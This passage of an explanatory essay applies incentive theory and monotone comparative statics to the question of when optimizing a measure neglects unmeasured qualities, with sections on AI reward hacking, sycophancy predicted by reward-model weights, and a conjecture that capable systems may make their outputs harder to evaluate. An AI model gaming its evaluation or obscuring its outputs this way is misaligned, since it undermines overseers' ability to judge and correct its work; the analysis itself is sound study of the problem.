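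The employer can also divide the tasks between people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two equally able workers, one person should be responsible for each small task, with the easiest tasks to measure going to one worker and the hardest to the other. The employer can then pay a strong bonus for the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

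Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that this exaggerates an employer's freedom to rearrange work. A school might have different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking, but a factory worker who makes parts quickly can always take less care over them.

### What effort costs an AI system

It is not obvious what C would mean for an AI system, which doesn't get tired or bored. But part of C for a worker is that time spent on one task is not available for another, and an AI system also has limits, such as the amount of computation it may use on an answer. The teacher's willingness to do unpaid work may also have a counterpart in any tendencies the system gained from training besides the tendency to raise its score.

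Risk aversion has no clear counterpart, but the case for weak incentives does not depend on it. With rσ² = 0, the teacher's best α is 0.5 for substitutes and 1.5 for complements, compared with 1 for independent tasks. Baker (1992) shows more generally, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, even a risk-neutral agent will not usually have ideal incentives. The principal's loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

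Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. (Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation.) In their model, an output has many dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a fixed budget of resources among the dimensions. The quality of each dimension depends only on the resources spent on it (production is separable), with diminishing returns.

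The system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Its weight on quality i is λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, where r_i is the quality's weight in the evaluation, w_i is the principal's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system's behavior follows the evaluation instead of the principal's goals. If the evaluation leaves a quality out, r_i is zero and the system's weight on it is only (1 − λ)w_i.

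Wang and Huang prove that such a system never spends more than the ideal amount on an unmeasured dimension, and spends less whenever both amounts are positive. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, but the evaluation covers only one. Let the quality of each be the square root of the resources spent on it, let r_i = w_i = 1 for the measured dimension, and let the budget be 100. The ideal is to spend 50 on each. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 80 on the measured dimension and 20 on the other, and with λ = 0.9, it spends 99 and 1.

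The paper calls its five axioms minimal and its result inevitable. But a fixed budget and separable production guarantee that the dimensions compete, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint does.

A larger budget helps the unmeasured dimension here, because doubling the budget doubles the amount spent on each dimension. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a complete proof, that increasing the budget stops being safe at some level of capability. Once further spending on quality brings little return, the system may start to spend part of its budget on making its outputs harder to evaluate.

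### Predicting which qualities will suffer

The *distortion index* of a dimension is the system's weight on it divided by the principal's weight. Wang and Huang suggest calculating it before deployment. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs, and they can estimate the system's weights by measuring how strongly that score responds to each dimension. Expert judgments or user studies can supply the principal's weights. For instance, if the people who rate answers can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will give too much weight to user satisfaction, and the index will predict sycophancy.

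Only relative weights affect how a fixed budget is divided, so a dimension's index is informative only in comparison with the indices of other dimensions. Wang and Huang are therefore mistaken when they say that a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, if the evaluation's weight on the measured dimension is 0.8 instead of 1, that dimension's index is 0.9, but the system still spends about 76 on it, far more than the ideal 50.

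Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse as AI systems gain access to more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that affect quality, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. The number of dimensions that the evaluation covers usually grows more slowly. This implies that coverage falls toward zero, as they conclude, but it doesn't follow that distortion keeps growing, as they also conclude. Suppose every pair of tools adds a dimension, the evaluation covers five dimensions per tool, and λ is 0.9, with the weights and square roots as in the two-dimension example.

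| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Share covered | Quality lost compared with the ideal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 4% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 23% |

The worry is reasonable, because the loss grows tenfold at first. The loss then shrinks because, when the evaluation covers almost nothing, the system spends most of its budget according to the principal's own weights. The same reasoning applies to the contractor's fixed payment. The loss could keep growing if developers put more and more weight on the few dimensions they can still measure. Wang and Huang propose an experiment that would help settle this. Researchers would give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and track its quality on dimensions that the evaluation omits.

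### When work on one quality also improves another

Wang and Huang concede that effort on different dimensions may not be fully separable. Careful reasoning, for example, may improve both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer, so effort on a measured dimension can also benefit an unmeasured one. They say that this weakens the distortion but does not eliminate it as long as the correlation is imperfect.

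Shared effort can eliminate the loss from leaving a task out of the evaluation. Suppose the evaluation covers accuracy but not coherence, and each unit of effort spent on accuracy does half as much for coherence as a unit spent on coherence directly. Suppose also that the quality of each is the square root of the effort that benefits it. With a budget of 100, a system optimizing only its score spends everything on accuracy, so accuracy is 10 and coherence is about 7.1. A user who values both equally would choose the same allocation, because moving 10 units to coherence would raise it to about 7.4 but lower accuracy to about 9.5, reducing the total. If the benefit to coherence were a fifth instead of a half, the user would want about 31 units spent directly on coherence. The system would still spend none, but total quality would be only about 4 percent below the best possible.

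*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a model that allows for both kinds of relation. The model has a budget for the computation that a language model may use to produce an answer, and constraints that tie the dimensions of an output together to represent the limits of the language model's abilities. The paper compares these constraints to the substitutes and complements of multitask models.

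In one of their examples, the model cannot produce undesirable content without producing at least as much desirable content. Suppose the budget is 2, and the reward is 1 for each unit of undesirable content and 0.2 for each unit of desirable content. The model would put the whole budget into undesirable content if it could, but the constraint leads it to put half into desirable content, which earns a fifth as much per unit.

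Another example reverses the constraint, so that the model cannot produce desirable content without at least as much undesirable content. Hallucinations might be like this if a model cannot avoid them without getting worse in other ways. Half of the budget then goes to undesirable content, even if desirable content earns twice as much reward.

The designer's remedy resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's division of jobs between identical workers. The designer gives two copies of the same model different rewards, so that each output contains the desirable content and a different kind of undesirable content. Keeping only what the outputs share leaves just the desirable content, which no single reward could have achieved under the reversed constraint. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan illustrate their theory with language models that generate lists of references. This toy task doesn't show which constraints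 hold when AI systems do economically valuable work.

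## A formal test of whether stronger optimization helps

So far we have worked out how a stronger incentive affects an unmeasured attribute by writing down formulas for output and cost and solving for the agent's best choice. Nobody has such formulas for a real factory or AI system. *Monotone comparative statics*, a method from economics, needs much less information because it predicts only whether the best choice rises or falls when something else changes.

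### Definitions

Suppose a manager chooses equipment, k, and workers' health, h, to maximize a payoff f. The payoff also depends on θ, the weight on measured output, which the manager can't choose.

The payoff has *increasing differences* in h and θ if extra health is worth at least as much to the manager when θ is higher. For a given k, and for any h′ > h and θ′ > θ:

f(h′, θ′) − f(h, θ′) ≥ f(h′, θ) − f(h, θ)

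We can plot the payoff against θ as two curves, one for healthy workers and one for sick workers. The healthy curve may start below the sick curve, because health costs money. But the healthy payoff minus the sick payoff never falls as θ increases.

Supermodularity, which the factory example introduced, applies the same idea to two things, both of which the manager chooses. We can represent the payoff as the height of the land on a map where k increases to the east and h increases to the north. The payoff is supermodular if, for every rectangle with sides running north–south and east–west, the climb from south to north is at least as large along the eastern side as along the western side. For smooth functions, this means the cross-derivative is never negative.

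A *sublattice* is a set of options with no trade-offs built into it. On the same map, if the set contains the northwest and southeast corners of a rectangle, it must also contain the other two. Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, describes this as complementarity in the constraints, meaning that doing more of one activity does not reduce the possible level of the other. If the manager can choose any k and any h up to 10, the options form a sublattice. The plans that satisfy k + h ≤ 1 do not form one, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed but (1, 1) is not.

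### Topkis's theorem

Topkis proved in 1978 that if the options form a sublattice, and the payoff is supermodular in the choices and has increasing differences between the choices and θ, then raising θ never lowers the best choices. (If several plans tie, this applies to the highest and lowest of the best plans, where these exist.)

Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives a short proof, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose the theorem were false, and the only best plan was k = 1 and h = 3 at a low θ but k = 4 and h = 2 at a high θ. At the low θ, the third unit of health must then be worth having with 1 unit of equipment. By supermodularity, it is worth at least as much with 4 units of equipment. By increasing differences, it is worth no less when θ is high. So at the high θ the manager would do better with k = 4 and h = 3, which contradicts the assumption that the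 plan with h = 2 was best. The options must form a sublattice so that the two other plans in the comparison, k = 1 with h = 2 and k = 4 with h = 3, are available to the manager.

The proof only compares the payoffs of four plans, so it works even if the payoff has jumps and kinks, or if the only choice about health is whether to install a ventilation system. The usual calculus method finds how fast h changes with θ by dividing one second derivative of the payoff by another. This method requires a smooth payoff with diminishing returns (strict concavity) and a best choice that isn't at the edge of the available range.

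### A weaker condition

Whether a payoff is supermodular depends on the scale we use to measure it, but the best choice does not. In one of Yildiz's examples, the payoff is 0 with neither of two activities, 1 with only one and 3 with both. This is supermodular because 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Taking the square root of each payoff keeps the choices in the same order, but the new payoff is not supermodular because 1.73 + 0 is less than 1 + 1.

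Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replace Topkis's conditions with ones that depend only on how the manager ranks plans. The *single-crossing property*, which replaces increasing differences, requires that if the manager prefers more health at a low θ, the manager still prefers it at a high θ. On the graph, the healthy curve can cross the sick curve only once, from below, though the gap between them may shrink afterwards. *Quasisupermodularity*, which replaces supermodularity, requires that if going north is an improvement on the western side of a rectangle, it is also an improvement on the eastern side. Like Topkis's conditions, these don't require smoothness or concavity, because they only involve comparing pairs of plans.

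Milgrom and Shannon prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the best choices to rise both with θ and with the set of options. The conditions are necessary only if the prediction must hold for every set of options, so in a particular factory, health may rise with θ even if they fail.

Under the weaker condition, single crossing, the choice can fall as θ rises if the agent pays for what it uses. Suppose a safety program adds 3 to a manager's revenue when θ is low and 1 when θ is high. Single crossing holds because the program raises revenue in both cases. But if the program costs 2, the manager adopts it only when θ is low. Sarver shows that only increasing differences guarantees that the choice will not fall, whatever the price.

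### Raising the weight on the measure

Now let the agent maximize

θ·y(k, h) − c(k, h)

where y is the measure and c is the cost. One more unit of health adds θ·y_h − c_h to the payoff, where subscripts again stand for derivatives. Raising θ by 1 changes this by y_h, so increasing differences requires that y_h is at least zero and, by the same argument, that y_k is too. Supermodularity requires θ·y_kh − c_kh to be at least zero. This is true at every θ from zero up if y_kh is at least zero and c_kh is at most zero.

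So health rises with θ, or at least doesn't fall, if the agent can choose k and h freely and three conditions hold:

- health and equipment are both useful to the measure, or at least don't reduce it
- they are complements in production, or independent
- they are not substitutes in cost.

The last two conditions can partly make up for each other. If health and equipment are substitutes in cost, strong enough complementarity in production can still make the payoff supermodular, especially when θ is large. In the teacher's case only the third condition matters, because the score omits higher-order thinking.

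One of Sarver's examples shows that stronger optimization can reduce an attribute even when that attribute raises the measure. In our notation, the measure is 3k + h and the cost is (k + h)² + k² + h² − 2h. The attributes are substitutes in cost, so more of one raises the marginal cost of the other. At θ = 1 the agent chooses 0.5 of each. At θ = 2 it chooses k ≈ 1.33 and h ≈ 0.33, and at θ = 4 it chooses k = 3 and h = 0. Raising θ strengthens the incentive to choose h, but it strengthens the incentive to choose k so much more that h falls.

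All three conditions hold when y = 4(kh)^(1/4) and the cost is k + h. The agent adds equipment until θ·h^(1/4)/k^(3/4) = 1, and adds health until the same equation holds with k and h swapped. This gives k = h = θ². Doubling θ from 1 to 2 raises health from 1 to 4 and output from 4 to 8.

In *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) suggest separating such a change into a direct effect and an indirect effect. The direct effect of doubling θ, with equipment held at 1, would raise health only to about 2.5. The indirect effect arises because healthier workers make equipment more productive. The agent therefore raises equipment to about 3.4, which makes it worth raising health to about 3.8, and so on until both reach 4. In Sarver's example, the indirect effect works against the direct one.

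An increase in capability can have the same effect as an increase in θ. If a better agent gets twice as much output from any combination of equipment and health, its payoff is 2θ·y − c, the same as if θ had doubled. Other improvements could change y itself, for example by letting the agent produce output without healthy workers.

### A fixed budget

Now suppose that k + h must equal 2. The agent chooses the split that gives the most output, k = h = 1, whatever θ is, so doubling θ has no effect on health.

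Health and equipment are still complements in production, because the output formula is the same as before. But the set of options has changed. It includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (2, 2), so it isn't a sublattice and Topkis's theorem doesn't apply. Two attributes can therefore be complements in the objective while competing for resources. People who disagree about whether output and health are complements may be thinking about different parts of the problem.

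A limit on resources can also turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose a worker spends k hours on production and h hours on maintenance, and the measure counts only k. The total effort is k² + h² − kh, so the tasks are complements in effort, meaning that more time on one lowers the marginal effort of the other.

| θ | Hours of production and maintenance, no limit | Hours of production and maintenance, six-hour shift |
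|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 6 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 12 | 8 and 4 | 5 and 1 |
| 18 | 12 and 6 | 6 and 0 |

With no limit on hours, maintenance always rises with θ, as the theorem predicts. In a six-hour shift, it rises until the worker runs out of time, then falls to zero. An AI system that may use only a fixed amount of computation per task is like the worker with a six-hour shift. A system that can buy more computation whenever that is worthwhile is more like the worker with no limit.

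The second half of the shift column illustrates a result in a preprint of Quah's *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*. If a change in the objective favors only one variable, that variable never falls, under any constraints and with or without complements. Here θ favors production, and once production and maintenance must add up to 6, more production means less maintenance.

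### A larger budget

"Stronger optimization" can also mean that the agent has more resources. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem covers larger sets of options, but it is hard to apply to budgets. It requires that if we take one plan from the smaller set and one from the larger, and combine the higher h with the higher k, the result belongs to the larger set. With budgets of 2 and 3, we could take h = 2 from the smaller budget and k = 3 from the larger, but the combined plan would cost 5, which exceeds the larger budget.

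Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, solves this by ordering the sets differently, in effect replacing the rectangle with a parallelogram that leans backward. With equipment listed first, its corners could be (0, 2) and (2, 0) on a budget of 2, and (1, 2) and (3, 0) on a budget of 3. All four plans are affordable. The condition on the objective is that if the agent prefers to give up 2 units of equipment for 2 units of health, choosing (0, 2) over (2, 0), it must still prefer to do so when it has 1 more unit of equipment, choosing (1, 2) over (3, 0). If this holds for all such parallelograms, health never falls as the budget grows.

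In the preprint, Quah proves that supermodularity and concavity together are enough for every choice to rise with the budget. His *Supplement to “The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems”* (2007) gives a simple version for two variables. Suppose equipment and health are both useful. Health then does not fall as the budget grows, provided that equipment has constant or diminishing returns and more equipment doesn't reduce the marginal gain from health.

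This explains why health grew with the budget in some of the factories at the start but stayed at 25 in the additive one, which had neither complementarity in production nor diminishing returns to equipment.

Topkis's theorem does not need concavity, but we need some form of it when there is a budget. Suppose output is k²/100 + 10√h, so that each unit of equipment adds more than the last. With a budget of 50, the manager spends everything on health. With a budget of 100, the manager spends about 93 on equipment and 7 on health. The larger budget makes it worth switching to mass production, so spending on health falls by 86 percent, even though more equipment never reduces the gain from health.

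### What people would choose

Even if health rises with θ, people may not be better off, because health and equipment both have costs. We also want to compare the agent's choice with the one people would make.

Amir and Rietzke give conditions for comparing the choices of two decision-makers, a planner and an agent. Suppose that an extra unit of anything is worth at least as much to the planner as to the agent. If the options form a sublattice and either party's objective is supermodular, the agent chooses no more of anything than the planner does. The result also holds if only some third objective that lies between the two is supermodular. Milgrom and Shannon's conditions would require both objectives to be quasisupermodular.

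Amir and Rietzke apply this to a monopolist that sells several goods and a planner who maximizes social welfare. The monopolist makes too little of every good if selling more of any good does not raise its revenue from the units it already sells, and if social welfare is supermodular. Welfare is supermodular, for example, when consumers use the goods together and making more of one does not make the others more expensive to produce.

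In the factory example with y = 4(kh)^(1/4), suppose people value each unit of health at 0.75 in addition to its effect on output. They would choose k = 2 and h = 8, which gives output of 8 and a total value of 4 after costs.

| θ | Equipment and health, each | Output | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 1.6 | 2.56 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | −4 |

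At θ = 1 the agent gives output its true weight, but it produces only half as much output as people would choose, because neglecting health makes equipment less worth buying. If people can reward only output, they should give it a weight of 1.6, more than it is worth to them, to get more health.

This has a limit. At θ = 4 the workers are twice as healthy as people would choose, but people would be better off if the factory closed, because the agent uses 32 units of resources to produce benefits worth 28.

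### Testing for complements in data

Topkis's theorem suggests that when one of several complements becomes cheaper, firms should use more of it and more of the others. In the same factory at θ = 1, if the price of equipment falls to a quarter of its original level, the manager raises equipment from 1 to 8 and health from 1 to 2.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this kind of reasoning in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain why firms were moving away from mass production. As flexible machines and computing became cheaper, it became profitable for them to adopt a group of practices together, such as shorter production runs, lower inventories and more frequent product changes. In *Complementarities and Fit* (1995), they extended the argument to strategy and organizational structure. If practices support each other, a firm that copies just one of them from a successful competitor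 may gain little.

Firms may adopt two practices together even when the practices aren't complements, because they choose practices using knowledge of their own costs and returns that researchers can't see. Good managers, for instance, might adopt both ventilation and new machines even if neither makes the other more productive. Athey and Stern build this problem into their model in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*.

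Comparing the firms' performance may not solve the problem. Suppose each practice adds 2 to output, with no complementarity, and firms with neither practice produce 10. Firms with one practice produce 12. If the firms with both also have better managers, who add another 5, they produce 19 instead of 14. A researcher who doesn't know about the managers will conclude that combining the practices adds 5 beyond their separate effects.

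The bias can also hide real complementarity. Suppose that performance averages 10 in firms with neither practice, and that in a typical firm either practice alone adds 1 while both together add 5, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. But suppose the firms that adopt only one practice are unusual ones in which it adds 4. The averages are then 14 for firms with one practice and 15 for firms with both. The second practice appears to add only 1 when the first added 4, so the practices look like substitutes. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein, 2007) discusses a further difficulty caused by clustering. If nearly all firms adopt either every practice or none, there is little data for estimating each practice's marginal effect.

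Athey and Stern propose estimating equations for productivity and for the adoption of each practice together. This requires observing something that affects adoption but is unrelated to the hidden returns. A law that requires ventilation in some regions might work, if the regions passed it for reasons unrelated to how their factories were run. Researchers could then see whether factories under the law get more from their new machines than other factories do.

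They could also see whether these factories buy more machines, but a budget can distort this test. A factory with a fixed amount to spend would have to buy fewer machines to pay for the ventilation, even if the two are strong complements in production. The number of machines therefore shows the law's practical effect on equipment, but it isn't a reliable test of whether ventilation and machines are complements.

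*Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom 2012) surveys the research on complementary practices. Much of the evidence on computers and the way firms organize work comes from case studies. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* uses survey data instead, and stresses that economically representative evidence that the two together explain the productivity growth of the early 2000s is hard to find. Its results may capture only short-run effects, and the factory example shows that the response to a change is smaller before complements have had time to adjust.

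Experiments avoid the problem of selection because the researcher changes the incentive directly and can then measure whether the spillover to the unrewarded task is positive or negative. This should be easier with AI systems than with firms, because a researcher can run the same system many times with different weights on its measure. But the result may not hold outside the range tested. In the six-hour shift, a researcher who raised θ from 3 to 6 would see maintenance double, but would not see that it falls back to its original level at 12 and disappears at 18.

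## How far gains in one good can make up for losses in another

An agent's measure and its options determine whether it will cut health. How much people lose when it does depends on how far extra output can make up for worse health. Economists often describe this with a welfare function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

W = [a·y^ρ + (1 − a)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here y is output, h is health, and a is the weight on output, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, σ is infinite and W is a weighted average, so a unit of output always makes up for the same amount of health. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and W becomes the Cobb–Douglas function y^a × h^(1−a). As ρ falls without limit, σ approaches 0 and W depends only on the scarcer good.

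### Ten times the output, a tenth of the health

Suppose a = 0.5 and output and health both start at 10 on some index, so W is 10 whatever σ is. An agent then raises output to 100 while health falls to 1. The table shows the resulting W, and the output people would need to keep W at 10 after smaller and larger losses of health.

| σ | W when output is 100 and health is 1 | Output needed if health falls to 9 | If health falls to 6 | If health falls to 1 |
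|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 11.25 | 30 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 10 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 11.05 | 15.0 | 28.4 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

The same change makes people five times better off or five times worse off, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes W = 1/(0.5/y + 0.5/h). However large output (y) gets, W stays below 2h, because the 0.5/h term remains. So once health (h) has fallen to 5, no amount of output can bring W back to 10.

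Welfare has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling is very high if σ is only just below 1. At σ = 0.9 it is 512 times h, and the agent's change reduces W only to about 7.5. Above 1 there is no ceiling. At σ = 2, people with no health at all would still have W equal to a quarter of output, which is hard to believe if h = 0 means that they are dead. (W cannot fall below 0, so these losses are limited, unlike the ones that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive from their compactness condition.)

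### The same σ in production and in value

The formula can also describe production from two inputs, such as equipment and health, or human and machine labor. The example below assumes a budget of 100 and weights of 0.7 on equipment (or output) and 0.3 on health. In the second column, the formula gives output, which the manager maximizes. In the third, the formula gives people's welfare, but the manager still maximizes output, which depends only on equipment.

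| σ | Spending on health if the formula describes production | Welfare lost, compared with the best division, if it describes what people value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | None |
| 2 | 16 | 16% |
| 1 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 100% |

This is the trap in the word "complement": a low σ protects health in production but makes its loss disastrous in value.

Economists who estimate σ usually call two goods complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Equipment and health are substitutes in this sense when σ is 2 in the production column, but each still raises the marginal contribution of the other, so they are also complements in production.

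### How welfare accounting chooses σ

Anyone who sums up a country's welfare in one number has to decide how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into a single statistic. They find that it is highly correlated with GDP per person, but the two often differ by a lot. Western Europe is considerably closer to the United States by their measure than by GDP per person, and many developing countries are further behind. Mortality contributes most to these differences, so the results depend heavily on how the measure weighs consumption against length of life. As with the two factories whose owners spent a fifth of their budgets on health, the high correlation doesn't show that maximizing GDP would be safe.

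When the omitted good is the natural environment, the choice of σ has long been disputed. Under *weak sustainability*, human-made capital can largely replace natural capital, so a country may cut down forests if it builds enough machines and schools. Under *strong sustainability*, human-made capital cannot do this, so the country has to preserve the natural capital itself. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) points out that many measures of wealth follow the weak approach, often implicitly.

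The World Bank's 2021 report *The Changing Wealth of Nations*, for example, values the benefits of forests other than timber, such as recreation and wildlife habitat, over 100 years. It keeps the value per hectare constant after inflation, even though people are expected to become much richer. In the welfare function above, this is correct only if forests and goods are perfect substitutes. Drupp and colleagues calculate that the forests would be worth 40 percent more at their own estimate of σ for forests (about 1.5), 72 percent more at σ = 1, and around 280 percent more at σ = 0.5.

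### The rising price of what stays scarce

These adjustments use a rule that Hoel and Sterner (2006) set out in *Discounting and Relative Prices*. The value of a unit of health, or of the environment, is the amount of output that would make up for losing it. With equal weights this is (y/h)^(1/σ). In the worked case it starts at 1, and after the agent's change it is still 1 for perfect substitutes, but 10 at σ = 2, 100 at σ = 1 and 10,000 at σ = 0.5. Over time it grows at a rate of

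(growth rate of output − growth rate of the environment) / σ

If output grows by 2.5 percent a year and the environment stays the same, the relative price of the environment rises by 5 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and by about 1.7 percent at σ = 1.5.

This rise in price can offset discounting, the practice of giving less weight to future costs, partly because people will probably be richer when they bear them. In one of Hoel and Sterner's examples, the conventional discount rate is 4.75 percent, so $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $1 today. When they include the rising price, the same amount of environmental damage counts as about $5 if σ is 1.5, $12 if σ is 1, and $89 if σ is 0.5.

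Hoel and Sterner also prove what eventually happens to welfare if output keeps growing and the environment keeps declining, both at constant rates. Welfare must eventually rise if σ is above 1, and must eventually fall if σ is below 1, however fast output grows. They illustrate the second case with an economy in which every sector grows except food and water. The little food and water that remained would soon account for almost all of the economy's value. They conclude that if σ is above 1, we "need hardly worry about the environment".

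But welfare may not begin to fall for a long time. Drupp and colleagues estimate that from 1993 to 2016 global GDP per person grew by 1.82 percent a year, while ecosystem services (the benefits people get from nature) shrank by 1.01 percent a year. If those rates continued, and the environment made up a tenth of total value at the start, welfare would begin to fall after about 100 years at σ = 0.5 and after almost 900 years at σ = 0.9.

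*An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) brought relative prices into the dispute over the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Critics had attacked the report's low discount rate. Sterner and Persson observed that the models on both sides assumed perfect substitutes, so that a dollar's worth of extra goods could make up for a dollar's worth of any climate damage. If people will have more mobile phones but less clean water, clean water should become more valuable. They set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 0.5 in DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and argued that this could justify even stricter limits on emissions than the Stern Review's, without its low discount rate.

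All of these calculations assume that output grows independently of the state of the environment. Drupp and colleagues caution that the two may be linked. Air pollution, for example, harms productivity as well as health. If output depends strongly enough on ecosystem services, a decline in those services will slow output growth, and their relative price will rise less. Likewise, the worked case could not arise in a factory that needs healthy workers.

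### Estimating σ from what people would pay

Few people buy clean rivers or wild species in a market, so researchers usually infer σ from surveys, using the price formula. If preferences have the form of the welfare function and two people live with the same environment, a person with 1 percent more income than the other should be willing to pay 1/σ percent more for a small improvement. This 1/σ is the *income elasticity of willingness to pay*.

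Drupp (2016), in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, used income elasticities from 18 valuation studies, which imply values of σ from 0.86 to 7.14. For a later and much larger meta-analysis, Drupp and colleagues screened more than 2,000 articles on what people would pay for an environmental benefit. They found 396 studies that reported both average income and average willingness to pay, which gave 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. After controlling for differences such as the survey method and the type of service, they found an income elasticity of 0.59, so doubling income raises willingness to pay by about 50 percent. That elasticity corresponds to σ = 1.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22.

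The elasticity varies widely around the average, from 0.43 for water purification (σ of about 2.3) to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values (σ of about 1.15). It is 0.82 in Europe but 0.28 in Asia. With few control variables, the overall elasticity drops to 0.38 and σ rises to about 2.6. Survey answers also have known weaknesses, since nobody has to pay the amount they name. If respondents anchor on figures in the questionnaire, their answers may vary too little with income, which would make the estimate of σ too high.

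*Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use a default income elasticity of 1, and therefore σ = 1. This is a compromise between survey estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 and expert judgments of up to 2, and it matches the way governments value reductions in the risk of death. Most current guidance holds the value of ecosystem services constant. Compared with that, the proposed default would raise the present value of a century of an ecosystem's services by 131 percent if incomes grow at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and the ecosystem doesn't change.

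The workshop slides *Relative Price Changes and Climate Policy under Heterogeneous Environmental Goods Dynamics* (Hänsel, Conte and Drupp, 2026) use a central value of about 0.9 for market goods and the environment. The final column below applies each value to the worked case, in which W starts at 10.

| Source | Basis | σ | W when output is 100 and health is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterner and Persson | Assumption in a climate model | 0.5 | 2.0 |
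| Hänsel and colleagues | Central value in a climate model | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Drupp and colleagues (2024) | Proposed default for governments | 1 | 10 |
| Drupp and colleagues (2023) | 396 survey studies | 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22) | 26 (20 to 33) |
| Drupp | 18 valuation studies | 0.86 to 7.14 | 6.6 to 46 |

These values are for environmental goods, and σ for health could be quite different. Even for the environment, they don't settle whether the agent's change would be a great improvement or a severe loss. Most of the survey estimates point to an improvement, but they come from very different circumstances.

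### Outside the observed range

The surveys cover small changes. The average willingness to pay in the meta-analysis is $164 a year, less than half a percent of average income, and where a study offered improvements of several sizes, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest. But it is hard to estimate σ from small changes. In the first table, people who lose one unit of health out of 10 need output of between 11 and 11.25 to make up for it, whatever σ is. When they lose nine units, they need output of at least 19, and for some values of σ no amount is enough. The estimates instead come from comparing people with different incomes, and they rely on the formula to connect those differences to large losses, which nobody in the surveys experienced.

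The formula also holds only if σ stays the same as people get richer, and the meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that it does. The elasticity is 0.67 in the lowest-income quarter of the sample, so σ is about 1.5 there, and 1.91 in the highest-income quarter, where σ is about 0.5. The estimate for the highest-income quarter is very uncertain, and splitting the sample at the median shows almost no difference between the halves. Still, a large increase in output would move people toward the top of the income range, where σ may be lowest.

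There may also be a threshold below which goods cannot make up for lost ecosystem services. Drupp's earlier paper models this by subtracting a subsistence requirement from the ecosystem services in the welfare function. He assumes that people need 15 percent of what they currently have. In his scenario, σ falls from 2 to 1.56 after 150 years and to 0.66 after 300 years, although people's preferences never change.

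A survey taken now would probably miss the threshold. Suppose people in the worked case need 1 unit of health to survive, and σ would otherwise be 2. At the starting point, where output and health are both 10, the requirement lowers σ only to about 1.9, a difference well within the meta-analysis's margin of error. When output reaches 100 and health falls to 1.1, σ is about 0.24.

Finally, an estimate for "the environment" or "health" as a whole depends on how far its parts are assumed to make up for each other. Good eyesight, for example, does not make up for a failing heart. In their meta-analysis, Drupp and colleagues take a simple average of the growth rates of different ecosystem services, which amounts to assuming that σ is 1 between them. They say they cannot properly test this. Hänsel and colleagues use a central value of only about 0.25 between environmental goods such as recreation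 and biodiversity. If parks improved from 10 to 19 while wildlife fell from 10 to 1, the ordinary average would stay at 10, but with σ = 0.25 and equal weights, the combined environmental good would fall to about 1.3. In Hänsel and colleagues' climate model, treating environmental goods as perfect substitutes for each other underestimates the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide by between 39 and 117 percent.

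### Can every loss be compensated?

People who think most losses can be compensated can point to how people behave. Hardly anyone would give up all their income for slightly cleaner air, and most people accept some health risk for better pay. Survey evidence also supports their view, since the confidence interval in the large meta-analysis lies entirely above 1. Growth can also continue in music, communication and computing, which use few natural resources.

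Even when σ is low, giving up some health for more output can raise W if output is what people lack. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a poor community has output of 1 and health of 10, so W is about 1.8. Doubling output while halving health would raise W to about 2.9. A rule against ever trading health for output would prevent this gain.

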